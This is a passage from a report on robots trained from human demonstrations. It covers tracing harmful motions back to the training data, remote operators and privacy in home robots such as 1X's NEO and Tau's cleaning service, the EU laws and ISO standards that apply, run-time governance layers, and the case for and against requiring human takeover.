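where $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make an action more likely, and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average training loss. A demonstration gets a high score if learning from it moves the parameters in much the same direction as learning the harmful motion would. For a network with billions of parameters nobody can compute $H$ exactly, and the formula assumes that training reached a well-behaved minimum, which is doubtful for a large neural network.

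Even exact scores can fail to identify the source of a behavior when many demonstrations show it. Suppose 100 of 200 demonstrations pass close to a person and the policy does so half the time. Removing one of those 100 lowers the rate only from 50% to 49.7%, so no single demonstration appears responsible. If one operator recorded 60 of them, removing all 60 lowers the rate to 40 in 140, or 29%. An investigator therefore has to test groups of demonstrations, and can form the right groups only if someone recorded who made each demonstration and how.

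The most convincing test is to retrain the policy without the suspected demonstrations and see whether the motion disappears. The investigator should do this several times with different random seeds, because two training runs on the same data can produce different policies. Retraining is practical when the suspected demonstrations are a few hundred used for fine-tuning, but rarely when they are part of the pretraining data.

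Existing methods mostly estimate how valuable a demonstration is for training, rather than whether it caused a particular harmful motion. Wan and colleagues name five representative methods. RINSE, for example, scores how smooth a movement is, and Re-Mix adjusts the weight given to whole datasets. These methods help developers choose data that raise performance, but a demonstration can be very valuable for getting cups onto shelves and still be the source of the close pass. There appears to be no published case in which investigators traced a real robot's harmful motion back to particular demonstrations.

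### Remote operators in homes

The first question after an accident with a home robot in 2026 is who was in control, since it could have been a remote operator or the robot itself. The best-documented example is NEO, a 30-kilogram humanoid made by 1X that costs $20,000 or $499 a month. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reported in July that NEO should reach American homes towards the end of the year and that operators would steer it at first. 1X, however, says on its product page that NEO works autonomously by default, and that the owner can schedule a company "Expert" to guide it through a chore it doesn't know, which also helps to train it.

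According to Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025), operators can't take over the robot without its owner's approval. The owner can bar them from certain rooms, the software can blur people in the video, and rings on the robot's head change colour while an operator is active. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* adds that the owner chooses which tasks the operators help with, and that NEO won't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things. Restricting what the robot can pick up is a sensible way to limit harm from a policy whose judgement nobody has tested, provided the robot can recognise what is hot.

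1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers the website, orders and job applications, but doesn't mention the robot's cameras or remote operators. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) require buyers to consent to that policy and cap the company's liability at the $200 deposit. The cap applies to the pre-order agreement. Separate terms of sale, which buyers see only when they purchase the robot, may treat footage and injuries differently.

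It is also unclear how much choice owners have about their data. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes 1X as saying that it doesn't sell the data or build profiles from them, and that owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO. But The Jerusalem Post reported that the company would ask pre-order customers to let operators look into their homes, and that people would do most of the work remotely at first. Opting out may keep an owner's footage out of the next policy's training data, but if NEO can't do a chore such as laundry alone, an operator still has to watch through its cameras to do it.

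Tau Robotics already cleans homes in San Francisco for $30 an hour. It began visits in late July 2026, and CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* describes a pilot programme open to 1,000 households. In early December, *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) reported that a person at a central site still operated each robot, with some help from AI. The Gadgeteer (2026) considers the main drawback to be that continuous video of the customer's home goes into an AI training set.

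Tau usually sends two robots, so if $30 covers both, it brings in $15 for each hour of an operator's time, before paying for the robots or the van. The company probably charges so little partly because it values the footage it gets from the households.

Tau also limits what can go wrong. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports that an adult must stay home for the whole visit and that the robots don't handle medication or cash. An adult in the room can notice a robot doing the wrong task, which a remote operator monitoring the robot's camera view might miss. Tau's publicity doesn't make clear how well customers can judge when to intervene.

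In both services, one adult agrees on behalf of everyone in the home, including children and guests. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that people near a robot may not know whether a remote operator or the built-in AI is controlling it. A coloured ring helps only those who know what the colour means. 1X says NEO's owner can also steer it from anywhere with a phone and a headset, so the person watching through its cameras may be a relative rather than an employee. A spoken announcement at the start of each remote session would inform visitors better and cost almost nothing.

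Some robot makers' videos also don't disclose whether the robot is autonomous or operated by a person. Token Runner checked ten videos from robot makers in October 2026. Three, all from Figure, stated that the robot was autonomous, one was partly labelled, and five gave no indication. The tenth, from 1X, had no captions to check. A buyer who mistakes an operator's skill in a video for the policy's will expect too much of the robot at home.

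### Remote access in factories

In factories the customer is an employer, and the published terms mostly cover machine data. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, for a four-legged industrial robot, says that customers may occasionally send the company service logs and performance metrics, and that the robot doesn't need an internet connection. The customer therefore has considerable control over what data leaves the site, but the workers whom the robot films have no say unless the employer, a union or national law gives them one.

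Much less information is available about remote steering. Public accounts of the Mercedes-Benz trial, for instance, give a success rate but do not establish whether anyone could take control of the robot remotely. A factory that allows remote steering should tell the people beside the robot, because they may expect a machine in automatic mode to keep to its usual movements.

### Which laws and standards cover learned behaviour

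Existing safety rules mainly concern motion, contact and control systems. Several newer ones mention machine learning, but the rules still don't cover most of what a policy learns from operators.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Relevance to learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Due to apply from 20 January 2027 | Covers machine learning that performs a safety function, and limits autonomous machines to a defined task and space |
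| EU AI Act | In force since 2024, but its high-risk duties for AI in products do not apply yet | Sets duties on training data, logs and human oversight for high-risk systems |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Published | Covers industrial robots and their work areas, with no test of learned choices |
| ISO 13482:2014 | Published, with a revision under way | Covers personal care robots, including hazards from wrong autonomous decisions |
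| ISO 25785-1 | In preparation | Will cover industrial robots that have to balance, where cutting the power can cause a fall |

The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess a machine's "self-evolving" machine-learning systems if they ensure a safety function. If a maker uses a conventional filter to limit speed and force, and a VLA to decide everything else, it can argue that only the filter has a safety function, although the VLA decides whether to hand hot coffee to a child. Makers could also dispute whether "self-evolving" covers networks that stop learning before sale. Other, broader provisions require the maker to consider the psychological stress of working near the machine as well as the danger of contact, and this could cover a robot that keeps passing too close to people's faces.

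The AI Act has a similar limit. Under the text adopted in 2024, a robot's AI generally counts as high-risk under the product rules only if it is either the product itself or a safety component, and the relevant product law also requires an outside assessment. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes the Act more broadly, as classifying autonomous robots as high-risk. Developers of systems that qualify must document where their training data came from and how they collected it, which is the closest thing to a legal duty to keep the records described above. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and industry groups have asked for machinery to be covered by the machinery rules alone, so the 2024 arrangement may not last.

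After an accident, product liability law may matter more than either. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person who presents a plausible claim can ask a court to order the maker to disclose evidence, and if the maker doesn't, the court presumes the product was defective. The directive doesn't require a developer to record operators' pay or headset delay, but it gives developers a reason to keep good records, which can show what they knew and tested.

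The standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. ISO 13482 is the most relevant because it requires makers to reduce the risk from wrong autonomous decisions, but it predates VLAs and doesn't prescribe a test such as HazardArena's matched tasks. The EU laws don't apply to a robot that cleans homes only in San Francisco.

### Run-time governance and its benchmarks

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate layer of software that enforces rules while the robot runs. The robot's planning model must request each skill before using it. The layer checks whether the robot has permission to use that skill in that place, monitors the execution, and can stop it, start a recovery or call a person. Because the rules stay outside the model, a hospital and a warehouse could use the same robot with different permissions, and an inspector could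 read the rules.

In 1,000 simulated trials, the layer blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions. Simpler filters that check a request before execution blocked them equally well. The layer's advantage appeared when conditions changed during a task. It reduced the share of these cases in which the robot continued unsafely from 100% to 22.2%.

This design suits robots such as HomeBody, in which a language model selects from a library of skills. It could enforce a rule like Tau's ban on handling medication, as long as the robot recognises the medication. It suits a cloned policy less well, because "carry the cup to the shelf" may be a single permitted skill, and the permission doesn't specify the movements that determine how close the robot comes to a bystander's face. Those movements still need a contact filter and tests with people present.

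In *EmbodiedGovBench*, Qin and colleagues propose ways to measure seven properties of such systems: respect for permissions, behaviour when conditions degrade, safe recovery, validity of the rules in new settings, safety after updates, speed of human override, and completeness of the records. Several of these cover things that success rates do not measure. For override, they would measure the time from when a person is needed to when the intervention takes effect, including how long the system takes to show that there is a decision to make. A complete record would show who requested an action, which check it passed and whether anyone overrode it.

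The same research group designed the governance layer and the benchmark, and both assume robots built from separate skills. Outside groups would need to test other designs before the scores could guide a purchase. For policies trained on demonstrations, the record should also identify the training data and calibration. Otherwise an auditor can establish that the robot had permission to carry the cup, but not why the robot carried it that way.

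### Whether human takeover should remain a requirement

Supporters of permanent takeover can argue that demonstrations do not capture an operator's ability to refuse an order, ask a question or notice that the robot is putting away the wrong thing. The Robot Report argues that 1X should treat teleoperation as a lasting service, with remote workers supplying judgement in homes, hotels and care for the elderly, and with clear disclosure of when they are in control. According to Token Runner, the chief executive of Zeroth, another robot maker, has said that teleoperation in the home will be necessary for safety.

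The opposing case begins with privacy, since a person who can take over must be able to see. It is also expensive, because the number of operators grows with the number of robots, unless each operator watches many and reacts later. 1X says it built NEO for full autonomy, and the start-up Gatsby, The Gadgeteer reports, said it had completed a fully autonomous clean of a San Francisco home in May. Operators also make mistakes. Let $h$ be the chance that a run would cause harm without takeover, $r$ the share of those harms that the operator prevents, $t$ the share of runs in which she takes over, and $g$ the chance that a takeover itself causes harm. The remaining risk is

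$$h(1-r) + t\,g .$$

Suppose a supervisor prevents 80% of the harms a policy would cause, takes over in 10% of runs, and causes harm in one takeover in 500. If the policy alone would cause harm in 100 of 100,000 runs, her supervision reduces this to 40. If a better policy would cause harm in only 20, her supervision raises the number to 24, because she prevents 16 harms but causes 20. These numbers are invented. No company has published real ones for a home robot, so neither side can yet show that it is right about safety.

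Much of the disagreement is easier to settle if the rules treat stopping and remote takeover separately. Everyone near a robot should always be able to stop it with a button or a word, which doesn't require a stranger to watch through its cameras. Remote takeover could remain compulsory for each task until trials without an operator show that the released version rarely causes harm. Dusting an empty room might meet that standard fairly soon. Feeding someone hot soup could take tens of thousands of trials, and even then that person might prefer to have an operator available.
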